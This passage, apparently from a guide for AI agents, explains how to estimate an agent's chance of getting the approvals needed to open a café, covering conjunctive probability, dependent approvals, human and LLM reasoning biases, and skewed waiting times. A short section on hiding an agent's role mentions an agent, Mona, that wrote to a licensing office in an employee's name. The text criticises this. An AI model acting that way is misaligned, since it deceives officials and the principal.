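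The rate could also be higher for an agent, because an agent may file more complete paperwork than a busy café owner. The Swedish municipalities that Tillväxtverket asked said incomplete applications are common, but the gain depends on how many past applications failed for that reason. Six of the 30 applications in the register ended in a refusal or a withdrawal. If two of those failed only because documents were missing, an agent that always attached them could raise the rate to at most 26 of 30, or 87%. Complete paperwork wouldn't help on a street where the office doesn't want another café.

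In software, extra supporting material hasn't helped agents much. Agents included test changes in 37% of the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, compared with 15% in an older collection of human fixes from other projects. But maintainers accepted 55% of the agents' fixes with test changes and 58% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance. Qi and colleagues also ran the tests from 28 merged fixes on the original code. In 17 cases the tests passed, so they couldn't show that the fix had achieved anything. Before attaching forty pages to a planning application, an agent should check that they contain something the official will need to know.

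For the café, the range for the change-of-use permit is now about 62% to 87%. With the other four percentages unchanged, the chance that all five steps succeed runs from 36% to 50%. The principal still needs a single figure, so the agent should average the possibilities, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. If it gives a 60% chance to equal treatment, 30% to the 10-point penalty and 10% to the 18-point penalty, the average for the permit is 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.1 × 62, or about 75%. The weights are guesses, so the agent should show them. It should also tell the principal that the 80% comes from people's applications and that it found no cases like its own.

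### Hiding the agent's role

The figures from Barrak and colleagues don't show that an agent can get closer to the human rate by passing as a person. Silent agents trailed people by 4 points and disclosed agents by 10, but silence may not have caused the smaller gap. A developer who submits an agent's work under their own name may have checked it first, and maintainers may already know and trust that developer. Claude's merge rate was about the same either way, at 88% for silent requests and 90% for disclosed ones. Many of the silent agents also weren't hidden, because their traces were in the public record.

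Hiding the agent also wouldn't fix poor work. The maintainers in METR's study didn't know which changes came from AI, and they still rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Where the rules require disclosure, hiding the agent adds the risk that a gatekeeper will find out and reject the application, or withdraw an approval after the principal has signed a lease and hired staff. It also deceives officials, as Mona did when it wrote to the licensing office in an employee's name.

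Undisclosed agent involvement also distorts the evidence for later estimates. After removing conventional bots, Barrak and colleagues found traces of AI agents in 12% of the pull requests that had appeared to be human. If agents conceal their part in permit applications, offices will record those applications as human, and nobody will be able to work out how agents' applications fare.

The principal can honestly get closer to the human rate by acting as the real applicant, which means reading and signing the application, checking its measurements, answering the office's questions and disclosing the agent's help wherever the rules require it. The Microsoft engineers found no fault with disclosed AI use when a person was named as the author. A planning official may react differently, but with the principal in this role, the 80% rate would come from much more similar applicants.

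## Combining several approvals into one probability

With the principal as the real applicant, the estimate for the change-of-use permit can stay at 80%, and the café's original table doesn't need to change. If the five steps are independent, the plan's *conjunctive probability*, the probability that all of several required events happen, is only about 46%. The plan looks more likely to work than that because its five percentages average 86% and none is below 75%.

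### The chain rule

Out of 1,000 attempts to open this café, preparation would succeed in 900. The landlord would consent in 90% of those, leaving 810. The planning office would approve 648, the food authority would register about 616, and the street authority would allow tables in about 462, or 46% of all attempts. If the principal gave up the tables, about 616 attempts would succeed, which is the 62% mentioned earlier.

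At each step, the percentage applies only to the attempts that have got that far. It is therefore a *conditional probability*, the chance of one event given that another has happened. For two events A and B, with a vertical bar for "given", the definition is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

To add a third event, the agent can treat "A and B" as a single event and apply the same formula again:

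P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

This is the *chain rule*, and it always holds, for any number of steps. The café calculation, 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.75, is a shortcut that multiplies each step's separate probability. It is correct only if success at the earlier steps doesn't change the chance of success at the later ones.

The chance that every step succeeds falls quickly as the number of steps grows. Five independent steps at 86% each have a 47% chance of all succeeding, and ten have a 22% chance. For five equally likely steps to have an 80% chance of all succeeding, each would need to be at about 96%.

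### Judging a plan by its steps

An agent that looks at the café's table and reports "about 75%" shows *conjunctive-probability neglect*. It judges the plan by how likely the individual steps are, and so overestimates the chance that all of them succeed. Psychologists documented this tendency in people decades ago.

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between gambles. One gamble paid if a single marble drawn from a half-red bag was red, a 50% chance. Another paid if seven draws in a row from a 90% red bag were all red, with each marble put back before the next draw. Most people preferred the second gamble, although it wins only 48% of the time. They also preferred the single draw to a gamble that paid if at least one of seven draws from a 10% red bag was red, although that wins 52% of the time. The odds differ by only two points in each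 comparison, so the choices show the direction of the error but not its size.

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, explained these choices by *anchoring*. People start from a number they already have, here the 90% for a single draw, and don't adjust it enough. In another experiment, students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, shown in either descending or ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman thought anchoring would make planners too optimistic, because a project such as developing a product usually needs a series of things to go right. By the same reasoning, people would underestimate the chance that a complex system fails, because any one of its many parts can break.

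An agent can overestimate the probability of a conjunction without ranking it above one of its parts. The *conjunction rule* states that A and B together can't be more probable than A alone, since every case of both is also a case of A. Breaking this rule is the *conjunction fallacy*. An agent that gives the whole café plan a 70% chance obeys the rule, because 70% is below the 75% for the seating permit, but its estimate is 24 points too high. An agent that says 80% both overestimates and breaks the rule, so the principal can see that something is wrong without knowing the true probabilities.

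The best-known experiments on the fallacy are in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who as a student had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The great majority ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". When the researchers replaced this description with just "a 31-year-old woman", almost nobody made the error.

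Their experiments with forecasts are more relevant to plans. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension at 0.47%. The extra event made the second forecast less probable, but it also supplied a reason for the suspension, and the average estimate was more than three times as high.

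A causal link made the error more common in other problems too. When 115 students compared "Mr F. has had a heart attack" with "Mr F. has had a heart attack and is over 55", 58% thought the longer statement more probable. In another group, whose longer statement said that an unrelated Mr G. was over 55, 29% made the same error.

An agent can tell a similar story about the café, in which the landlord likes the concept, a signed lease reassures the planning office, and the planning permit reassures the street authority. Each link makes the story more convincing but also adds an event that has to happen. Tversky and Kahneman warned against using such scenarios to estimate probabilities because the one way a plan succeeds is easy to imagine, while the many ways it can fail each seem unlikely. They also found that people made fewer of these errors when a problem was stated as numbers of cases,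 which is a good reason to explain the 46% to a principal as 462 cafés out of 1,000.

### The dispute over explanations

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the Linda result to *representativeness*, the tendency to judge probability by how well a description fits a typical member of a group. Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, reject that explanation. They cite experiments by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen in which people made the error just as often about the eyes and hair of imaginary aliens, even though nobody has a typical alien in mind. The error was also as common when one half of the statement concerned Linda and the other concerned a man named Bill.

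Costello and Watts propose that people reason correctly but with noise. In their model, a person recalls a sample of past cases and counts those in which the event happened, but misreads each case with some small probability *d*. The average estimate is then

estimate = (1 − 2d) × true probability + d

With *d* at 10%, a true 10% comes out as 18% on average, and a true 90% as 82%. Individual estimates vary around these averages, so the estimate for a conjunction is sometimes higher than the estimate for one of its parts. This should happen most often when those two probabilities are close, as they are when one part is unlikely and the other very likely. In one cited study, the error rate was as high as 85% for such pairs and as low as 10% when both parts were unlikely.

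A rival theory, that people average the probabilities of the parts, can't explain rates that low because it predicts the error at least half the time. The original noise model couldn't produce rates above 50%, so Costello and Watts extended it. The extended model fits better, but it is also more flexible, so the good fit is weaker evidence for it.

The theories predict different mistakes for the café. Someone who anchors on the chances of the single steps will guess well above the true 46%. Someone whose estimates are only noisy, with *d* at 10%, will guess 47% on average, but will put a ten-step plan with a true chance of 10% at 18%. None of these experiments tested plans that needed several outside approvals, so we can't tell from them which mistake is more likely for such plans.

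### Tests of language models

Early tests found similar errors in language models. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, January 2024) tested GPT-4 and three other models on 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. It combined each model's answers into sums that must equal zero if the probabilities are coherent, for example P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). The sums deviated from zero in the same pattern as those calculated from people's answers. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

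*ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced the forecasting test described earlier, found that models did significantly worse on questions that combined two events. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) paired claims with more specific versions. When asked directly for probabilities, GPT-4o rated the specific version less likely in 66 of 100 pairs, though the researchers counted ties as failures.

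Newer models do much better on such tests. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent Patterns of Probabilistic Reasoning in Humans and GPT-5*, gave GPT-5 a task that people had done in an earlier study. Some people had rated a conjunction as more likely than both of its parts. GPT-5 never did this, though it sometimes rated a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite almost always added up to 100%. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never broke the conjunction rule in English, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%.

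A good result on a textbook conjunction problem is weak evidence that a model can judge a plan, partly because the model may have memorised the answer. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on a conjunction problem about a person's job and activism, and on an edited version of it. All 500 of Jev's responses to the original were correct, and all 500 to the edited version were wrong. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) gives an example in which o1, an older OpenAI model, answered an altered problem by reciting the solution to the Linda problem.

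The conjunction rule also sets only an upper limit, so an agent that gave the café a 74% chance would pass any test of the rule even though its estimate would be 28 points too high. A more relevant test would check whether a model infers that a whole plan is probable because each step is. Philosophers call this mistake *conjunctivitis*, and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) includes it among its test problems. No published test seems to give models plans with several outside approvals and compare their overall estimates with what happened.

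In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) measured how inconsistent seven models' probability estimates were by asking each model for the probability of a claim and, in separate conversations, for the probabilities needed to calculate it. The direct and calculated answers differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Other models did worse, especially on claims that were true only if all their parts were. On some of these, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro gave direct answers that were too high relative to their own calculations, as anchoring would predict. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave direct answers that were too low, by roughly eight points near the middle of the scale. So an agent can't correct for this error without knowing whether its model's direct answers tend to be too high or too low. In every model, large gaps between the direct and calculated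 answers tended to come with larger errors, so they were a useful warning. When the two answers clearly disagreed, the calculated one was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini, but further off on average for Haiku and DeepSeek.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured incoherence in money. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Suppose an agent gives the seating permit a 75% chance and the whole café, which needs that permit, 80%, and will buy or sell bets that pay $1 at those odds. A bettor could buy a bet on the permit from the agent for 75 cents and sell it a bet on the café for 80 cents, keeping 5 cents. If the café succeeds, the two $1 payments cancel out. If it fails, the bettor owes nothing and may still collect on the permit.

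Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for probabilities about stock returns and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee from them. It ranged from about 0.2% of the amount staked for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, to about 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. In closer tests of GPT-OSS-120B, incoherence rose when some questions linked two stocks or several days, and irrelevant details could increase it tenfold. Giving the model a table of how often each outcome had occurred made it more coherent, but telling it to count the past outcomes itself and then apply judgement made it less coherent. This supports using a program to count and multiply, though results for share prices may not carry over to approvals such as planning permits.

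Making the probabilities consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, generated related questions for each question on ForecastBench, such as its opposite and broader or narrower versions. A forecaster based on GPT-5.1 answered them all separately. A smaller model, trained for this task, then revised the forecasts after reading them and the reasoning behind them. The average Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the reasoning, it improved by 2.7%. A model without that training removed every measured contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse.

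A contradiction is therefore a reason for the agent to re-examine its evidence, not just change a number until the estimates agree. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a check that suits the café. In separate conversations, the agent asks for the chance of the planning permit, the chance of the seating permit given the planning permit, and the chance of both. Answers of 80%, 75% and 70% conflict, because the first two imply a 60% chance of both (0.80 × 0.75). The agent should then find out what the 70% was based on.

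### When approvals depend on each other

If the percentages in the café's table are separate probabilities and nothing is known about how they are linked, the chance that all five steps succeed could be anywhere from 30% to 75%. Out of 100 cafés, preparation fails in 10, the landlord refuses 10, the planning office refuses 20, the food authority 5 and the street authority 25. If no café fails at more than one step, 70 fail and 30 succeed. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the 25 cafés without a seating permit include all the others that fail, and 75 succeed. In general:

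lowest possible chance = 1 − the sum of the failure probabilities (or zero, if that is negative)

highest possible chance = the probability of the least likely step

Both extremes are far-fetched for a café, but approvals can easily share a cause. Suppose the planning office and the street authority belong to the same council, which is equally likely to welcome new cafés or resist them. If it welcomes them, each office approves 95% of applications. If it resists, the planning office approves 65% and the street authority 55%. The averages are still 80% and 75%, but the chance of getting both permits is

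0.5 × (0.95 × 0.95) + 0.5 × (0.65 × 0.55) = 63%

With independent decisions it would be 60%. The chance that the whole plan succeeds rises from 46% to 48%, because refusals now tend to affect the same cafés.

An error in a shared document can have the same effect. Suppose the agent sends one drawing to all three offices, with a 10% chance that it contains a wrong measurement nobody has noticed. If the drawing is correct, the chances of approval are 85% for the planning permit, 100% for food registration and 80% for the seating permit. If it is wrong, they are 35%, 50% and 30%. These again average to the figures in the table, and the chance that the whole plan succeeds is 50%.

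The total is higher than 46% only because the table's percentages already allow for a possible mistake in the drawing, and simple multiplication counts that risk three times. If the agent had assumed a correct drawing when it estimated 80%, 95% and 75%, those percentages would leave out the risk, and including it would lower the total from 46% to 42%. The agent therefore needs to know what each percentage assumes. It should also have someone measure the pavement again, since that one check could improve three applications.

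One approval can also make another less likely. Suppose the planning office prefers to put cafés on busy streets, where there is less room for tables. Cafés with a planning permit might then have a 70% chance of getting a seating permit, while the rest have a 95% chance. The average is still 75%, but the estimate for a plan that needs both permits should use the 70%.

| How the steps are linked | Chance that all five succeed |
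|---|---|
| No café fails at more than one step | 30% |
| A planning permit makes a seating permit less likely | 43% |
| Independent | 46% |
| One council welcomes or resists cafés | 48% |
| Three offices receive the same drawing, which may be wrong | 50% |
| Failures overlap as much as possible | 75% |

The agent can avoid most of these difficulties by estimating how likely each approval is if the earlier ones have been granted. For the seating permit, it should ask how likely the permit is once the landlord has consented, the planning office has approved and the food authority has registered the café. In the single-council example, the answer would be 79% instead of 75%, because the planning permit is a sign that the council welcomes cafés. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the correct overall probability whether or not the approvals are independent.

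Past approval rates are often already conditional on earlier approvals. For example, most applicants for a seating permit probably have premises and permission to run a café there. If so, the street authority's 75% is the approval rate among applicants who have passed the earlier steps, and the agent can multiply by it without adjusting it. Raising it to 79% because the planning office had approved would count the same evidence twice. The agent should check who was in the sample before adjusting for dependence.

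### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying probabilities can also produce estimates that are far too low. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. Six 50% chances multiply to just under 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets implied a chance of about 75%.

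The markets' 75% is better evidence that 2% was too low than one surprising result, which could have happened even if 2% was right. A candidate who had already passed four difficult stages was probably stronger than Silver had thought, so the chances for the last two should have been higher than 50%.

Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, named this error the *multiple-stage fallacy* and identified three causes. People multiply separate probabilities when they need conditional ones, and even those who know to use conditional probabilities find it hard to imagine how much a run of successes would change their minds. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

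The tendency to choose middling probabilities could badly distort the café estimate. In Costello and Watts's model with *d* at 10%, intuitive estimates of the five steps would average 82%, 82%, 74%, 86% and 70%. Their product is 30%, although a direct guess at the whole plan would average 47%. An agent that put every step five points below its true probability to be safe would report 34%, and one that put every step five points too high would report 61%. Small errors in the same direction grow quickly when the probabilities are multiplied, which is a good reason to base each step's probability on counts of past cases.

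Splitting a decision into more stages can make the estimate worse. An agent might divide the planning decision into a completeness check, a consultation with neighbours, an official's report, a committee meeting and a final signature, and give each a cautious 90%. Multiplying these gives a 59% chance of approval, even though the office approves 80% of such applications. If the agent knows the rate for the whole decision, it should use that rate and treat the stages only as places where something might go wrong.

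Yudkowsky goes too far in advising against this kind of reasoning altogether. He cited as an especially bad example Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that people frozen after death would one day be revived. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that his estimate had used conditional probabilities and that no alternative route seemed likely enough to matter. He accepted that it is hard to fully imagine the earlier steps having succeeded. But listing the steps makes forecasters think them through, which he expects to reduce the planning fallacy.

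Kaufman also pointed out that people often multiply the rates for each stage to estimate a *conversion funnel*, such as the share of a website's visitors who buy something. Kaufman reports that this works much better than guessing the overall rate, but gives no figures. A website can count how many visitors reach each stage and how many continue, so its percentages are measured and conditional. Permit records could give the café agent similar figures, though from far fewer cases. In a discussion of Kaufman's estimate, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters there used the method all the time.

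The best check on the product is the success rate of whole projects, because that rate reflects any links between the steps. Suppose the agent finds 20 past attempts to open a similar café with outdoor tables, and 11 succeeded. That is a 55% success rate, but with so few cases the standard 95% interval runs from about 34% to 74%, so the result is consistent with the 46%. If 18 of the 20 had succeeded, the agent would have good reason to think that it had multiplied overcautious estimates, counted a risk twice or treated an optional approval as required.

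### Second chances and other routes

The 46% also assumes that one refusal ends the project. If the street authority refuses the tables, the agent may be able to apply again with fewer of them. Suppose the new application would have a 50% chance. The seating permit then succeeds if the authority approves the original application, or if it refuses that one and approves the new one:

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 87.5%

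With the other four figures unchanged, the chance that all five steps succeed rises from 46% to 54%. In the earlier lease example, where the principal needed better than even odds, this increase would turn an average loss of €3,200 into an average gain of €3,200, less the cost of applying again.

The 50% has to be the new application's chance of approval given that the first was refused. If the agent used the original's 75% instead, the total would be 58%, which is too high because a refusal is evidence that something is wrong with the case. The new application's chance depends mostly on the reason for the refusal. If the authority objected to the number of tables, a smaller plan may succeed. If the pavement is too narrow for any tables, the new application might have a 10% chance, and the total would be only 48%. Until the agent knows the reason, it should estimate the chance of approval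 under each possible reason and average those chances, weighted by how likely each reason is.

A second attempt helps most at the step least likely to succeed. If a second attempt had a 50% chance of success, allowing one for the planning permit would raise the total from 46% to 52%, while allowing one for the landlord's consent would raise it to only 49%. The agent should also check whether its past approval rates already include second attempts. If it counted each café once and recorded whether the owner eventually got the permit, the 75% includes them, and adding a retry would count them twice.

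*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how someone can make an outcome look likely by listing many ways it could happen, which is the opposite of the multiple-stage fallacy. If the agent imagines five ways to rescue a refused seating permit and gives each an independent 20% chance, it will calculate a 67% chance that at least one works. But an appeal, a smaller plan and a different layout could all fail because of the same narrow pavement. The agent should include only routes that the principal is willing to pay for, and estimate the chance of each assuming the earlier ones have failed.

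For this café, a second application counts only if the street authority can decide it before the end of week 26. If there is a 60% chance of that, the second application raises the chance of getting the seating permit by 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.60, or 7.5 percentage points, instead of 12.5, and the combined probability is 51% instead of 54%.

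## Estimating how long the task will take

The café's 46% is the chance that all five steps succeed, however long they take. The principal wants to open by the end of week 26, so the agent also has to estimate dates. It should separate the time it spends acting (*working time*) from the time it spends waiting for a gatekeeper to decide (*waiting time*).

Suppose the agent needs an hour and a half for each of the four applications, or six hours in all, and the planning office takes eight weeks to decide. These figures are invented, but the proportions are plausible. The wait is more than 200 times as long as all the agent's work. The opening slips by less than a day if the work takes four times as long as expected, but by almost three months if the office takes 20 weeks.

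### The agent's own work

Researchers have mostly tested whether agents can predict their working time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents how long they would need for each of 222 tasks, which ranged from exam questions to software projects and automated research. It then timed the agents on the same tasks in separate sessions with no time limit. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes.

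| Model | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error, in either direction | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6 times | 1.3 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9 times | 1.4 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8 times | About 3 times |

Fable's forecast for a single task was typically 2.6 times too long or too short, even though its medians of 15 and 13 minutes are close. A principal could improve Sol's forecasts by dividing them by three, because most of its error is consistent overestimation. That wouldn't help much with the other two, whose errors go in both directions.

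Some agents are much better at working for a set time than at forecasting how long a task will take. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents how long to work, Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, but Fable did so in only 4%.

Earlier models were worse at forecasting. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gave four models 68 short tasks, most of which took seconds. GPT-5's estimates averaged seven times the actual duration and GPT-4o's more than four times, while those of two small open models were usually too low. On six longer tasks with tools, GPT-5's estimates were 6 to 26 times the actual duration. The models seem to have learned how long tasks take people but not how fast they themselves run.

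Garikaparthi recommends recording how long each type of task takes and consulting that record next time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's results support keeping such a log. When estimating how long it had just worked, the agent Sol was typically off by 7% if it could see timestamps, but by a factor of more than five if it couldn't.

People usually make the opposite mistake and underestimate how long a task will take. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were finishing a thesis when they would hand it in. On average they predicted 34 days and took 56, and only 30% finished by their predicted date. The 56-day average leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true average was higher. Students who predicted longer times did tend to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted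 and actual times. *Backward planning* cites later studies that found the same optimism about personal, academic and work tasks.

In another of Buehler and colleagues' experiments, the optimism disappeared when students had to connect their prediction with how long similar work had taken them before. People who predicted when someone else would finish gave times that were too late. So a separate forecaster asked by the principal for the dates may be less optimistic than the acting agent, but its dates could be too late.

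None of this shows how well an agent can predict a planning office's decision time. Both tests of AI models timed only the model's own work, and no outsider had to answer. Garikaparthi points out that models have no experience of outside delays either, such as how long a user takes to reply. An agent that overestimates how long its own work will take could still underestimate the office's decision time, for instance by believing the target on the office's website. No published study seems to compare agents' forecasts of such waits with the actual waits. For the café, the agent's working time affects the agent's running costs more than it affects the opening date.

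### Why a typical wait is not enough

Offices decide most applications in a fairly similar time, but a few take far longer. The Council on Environmental Quality (2020), a White House office, timed 1,276 environmental impact statements, the studies that US federal agencies prepare before deciding on large projects. A quarter took less than 2.2 years from the first notice to the decision, half took less than 3.5 years, and a quarter took more than 6.0 years. The distribution is *skewed*, meaning the waits stretch much further above the median than below it. The mean was 4.5 years, a year above the median, because a few very long cases raise the mean but hardly affect the median.

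A café permit takes far less time, but waits for smaller decisions can also be skewed. The Planning Inspectorate (2026), which hears appeals against planning decisions in England, made 19,190 decisions in the year to June 2026. The median wait was 19.1 weeks and the mean was 29.3, with a standard deviation of 27.2 weeks. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation would wrongly give about 14% of appeals a negative wait. The Maryland Department of Planning reports a smaller gap between median and mean for 11,467 building permits in 2025, at 58 and 68 days.

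Neither figure tells the principal how likely a decision is by a given week. For that, the agent needs the share of past cases decided in time. If an office publishes only its mean and median, the agent can make a rough estimate by assuming a *lognormal* distribution, a common skewed curve in which the logarithms of the waits form a bell curve:

s = √(2 × ln(mean / median))

time by which 80% are decided = median × e^(0.84 × s)

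We can check this method against the environmental data. Using only the mean and median, and replacing 0.84 with 0.67 and −0.67, it predicts that the middle half of cases would take between 2.2 and 5.6 years. The actual range was 2.2 to 6.0 years. For English planning appeals, the method suggests that 80% are decided within about 42 weeks, more than twice the median.

An appeal might also do little to help the café. Suppose the planning office refuses the permit in week 13, and appeals there work as they do in England. Based on the same curve, the chance of a decision in the remaining 13 weeks is about one in three. Inspectors allowed 31% of ordinary planning appeals between April and June 2026, so an appeal would have about a one-in-ten chance of producing a permit in time. That estimate doesn't allow time for any building work.

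### What published waiting times leave out

Offices usually calculate waiting times from finished cases. San Francisco's median waiting times cover only planning applications approved during the period and exclude those that applicants cancelled or withdrew, according to the city's *Additional information on permit performance metrics*. An application that has been stuck for two years doesn't affect the median until the city approves it. The Planning Inspectorate had 9,772 open cases at the end of June, about half a year's worth of decisions, and none of them count towards its 19.1-week waiting time.

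The bias is easiest to see in recent applications. In its *Permit Volume & Processing Times*, the Canadian municipality of Halifax reports that commercial building permits took 39 days on average over a full year, but 27 days among those submitted in the past three months. For engineering permits, the averages were 22 and 12 days. No permit in the three-month averages can have taken longer than three months, because the slowest applications are still pending and aren't counted. Part of the difference may also be a real improvement.

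Finished cases can also make an office look slower than it is now. When an office clears a backlog, its latest decisions include many applications that have waited for years. San Francisco warns that its median times are longer because they include applications filed before it improved its procedures in January 2024. The Planning Inspectorate likewise says that the time taken on appeals decided in a given month is not an accurate guide to how long appeals filed that month will take.

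Some figures count only part of the wait. The Seattle Department of Construction and Inspections' *Construction Permit Performance* shows that 75% of permits for commercial alterations currently take up to 58 days, compared with the city's goal of 30. Those figures count only days "in City control", so the clock stops when the city asks for corrections and restarts when the applicant sends them. The department says that applicants wait roughly twice as long, which would be close to 17 weeks.

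An agent could shorten the part of the wait that depends on the applicant. Home alteration permits in Fairfax, Virginia, took an average of 2.25 weeks, and applicants held the application for 1.25 of those weeks (City of Fairfax, *Permit Review Metrics*, 2025). An agent that answered every question the same day could remove most of the applicant's share, if the principal was available to sign.

Deadlines can also be misleading, because a decision made after the deadline may still count as on time. Planning authorities in England have eight weeks to decide a minor application, but the applicant can agree to a later date. *Planning applications in England* (2026), the government's statistical release, shows that authorities decided 87% of minor applications on time in the first quarter of 2026 if agreed extensions are counted, but only 38% within eight weeks. For "other" developments, the figures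 were 90% and 56%. An agent that read "87% on time" as an 87% chance of a decision on a minor application within eight weeks would overestimate that chance by 49 percentage points.

Published times may also assume that the application is complete when filed. The City of Oakland's *Average permit processing turnaround times* gives up to 16 weeks for the design review of a small project on that condition. Swedish municipalities told Tillväxtverket that many applications are incomplete.

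For each published figure, the agent should therefore find out when the clock starts, whether it ever stops, and which applications are missing. When comparing two figures from the same office, it should also check that they measure the same period. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 2.2 years for statements issued in 2024, well below the office's earlier figure of 3.5. But the newer figure counts only the time to the final statement, while the older one counted the time to the agency's decision, so part of the difference comes from measuring a shorter period.

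### Including applications that are still pending

If the agent can get the individual records, it can avoid the bias from pending cases. Suppose 20 cafés have applied to the street authority for outdoor seating. Five got a decision within four weeks, four more within eight, and another three within twelve. The other eight are still waiting. Three of them applied exactly four weeks ago, two eight weeks ago, and three twelve weeks ago.

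If the agent counted only the twelve decided applications, it would estimate that 75% get an answer within eight weeks and 100% within twelve. Counting every pending application as a failure would give 45% and 60%, which is too pessimistic because some of those cafés haven't been waiting that long yet.

A *survival estimate* counts each pending application as undecided for the time it has waited so far, then drops it from the count. Medical researchers use the same method, called the Kaplan–Meier estimate, when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

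| Period | Applications followed through the period | Decided in the period | Share still waiting at the end | Chance of waiting at least this long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4 | 20 | 5 | 75% | 75% |
| Weeks 5–8 | 12 | 4 | 67% | 50% |
| Weeks 9–12 | 6 | 3 | 50% | 25% |

After four weeks, 15 applications are still waiting. Three of them were filed only four weeks ago, so the agent follows only the other 12 into the second period. Each figure in the last column is the product of the shares up to that point, by the chain rule. For example, the chance of still waiting after twelve weeks is 0.75 × 0.67 × 0.50, or 25%. The agent therefore estimates that 50% of cafés get an answer within eight weeks and 75% within twelve.

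The method assumes that the newer applications will progress like the older ones did, which won't hold if the authority has just lost half its staff. It also can't show what happens after week 12, because none of the cafés has waited longer than that. The agent should leave out withdrawn applications here, since they will never get an answer, but count them when it estimates the chance of approval. If refusals come faster or slower than approvals, it should use the times for approvals, because only those can lead to an opening.

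### Waiting for several offices

When waits happen one after another, they add up. If the landlord takes 3 weeks and the planning office then takes 12, the agent waits 15 weeks. When several offices consider applications at the same time, the agent waits only as long as the slowest office takes.

That is much faster than waiting for them one at a time, but the slowest of several offices is often slower than any one of them usually is. Suppose three independent offices each have an 80% chance of deciding within 12 weeks. The chance that all three do so is

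0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%

When three offices must decide, an agent is wrong to tell the principal "about 12 weeks, fairly sure" just because each office is fairly sure to meet that date. All three are less likely to meet it than any one of them, just as a whole plan is less likely to succeed than any single step. For an 80% chance that all three decide by week 12, each would need a 93% chance.

Delays at different offices may not be independent, because the same holidays or staff shortages can affect several offices at once. The Planning Inspectorate, for example, says that school holidays typically affect how many decisions it makes. If the three offices were always late together, the chance that all of them decide within 12 weeks would be 80% instead of 51%.

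### Simulating the opening date

Some of the café's waits follow one another and others overlap. The timetable also has to include steps other than approvals, such as fitting out the kitchen. The times below are invented, and each applies only if its step succeeds.

| Step | When it can start | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation and signatures | At once | 1 week |
| Landlord's consent | After preparation | 1 week (50% chance), 3 weeks (30%) or 6 weeks (20%) |
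| Change-of-use permit | After the landlord's consent | 8 weeks (50%), 12 weeks (30%) or 20 weeks (20%) |
| Permit for tables on the pavement | After the landlord's consent | 8 weeks (50%), 12 weeks (30%) or 20 weeks (20%) |
| Food registration | After the landlord's consent | 4 weeks |
| Fitting out the café | After the change-of-use permit | 4 weeks |

The agent can write a short program that plays out the project thousands of times. In each run, the program:

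1. Decides at random whether each of the five steps in the original table succeeds, using the chances given there. If any of them fails, the café doesn't open.
2. If all five succeed, picks a time for each step at random, according to the chances above.
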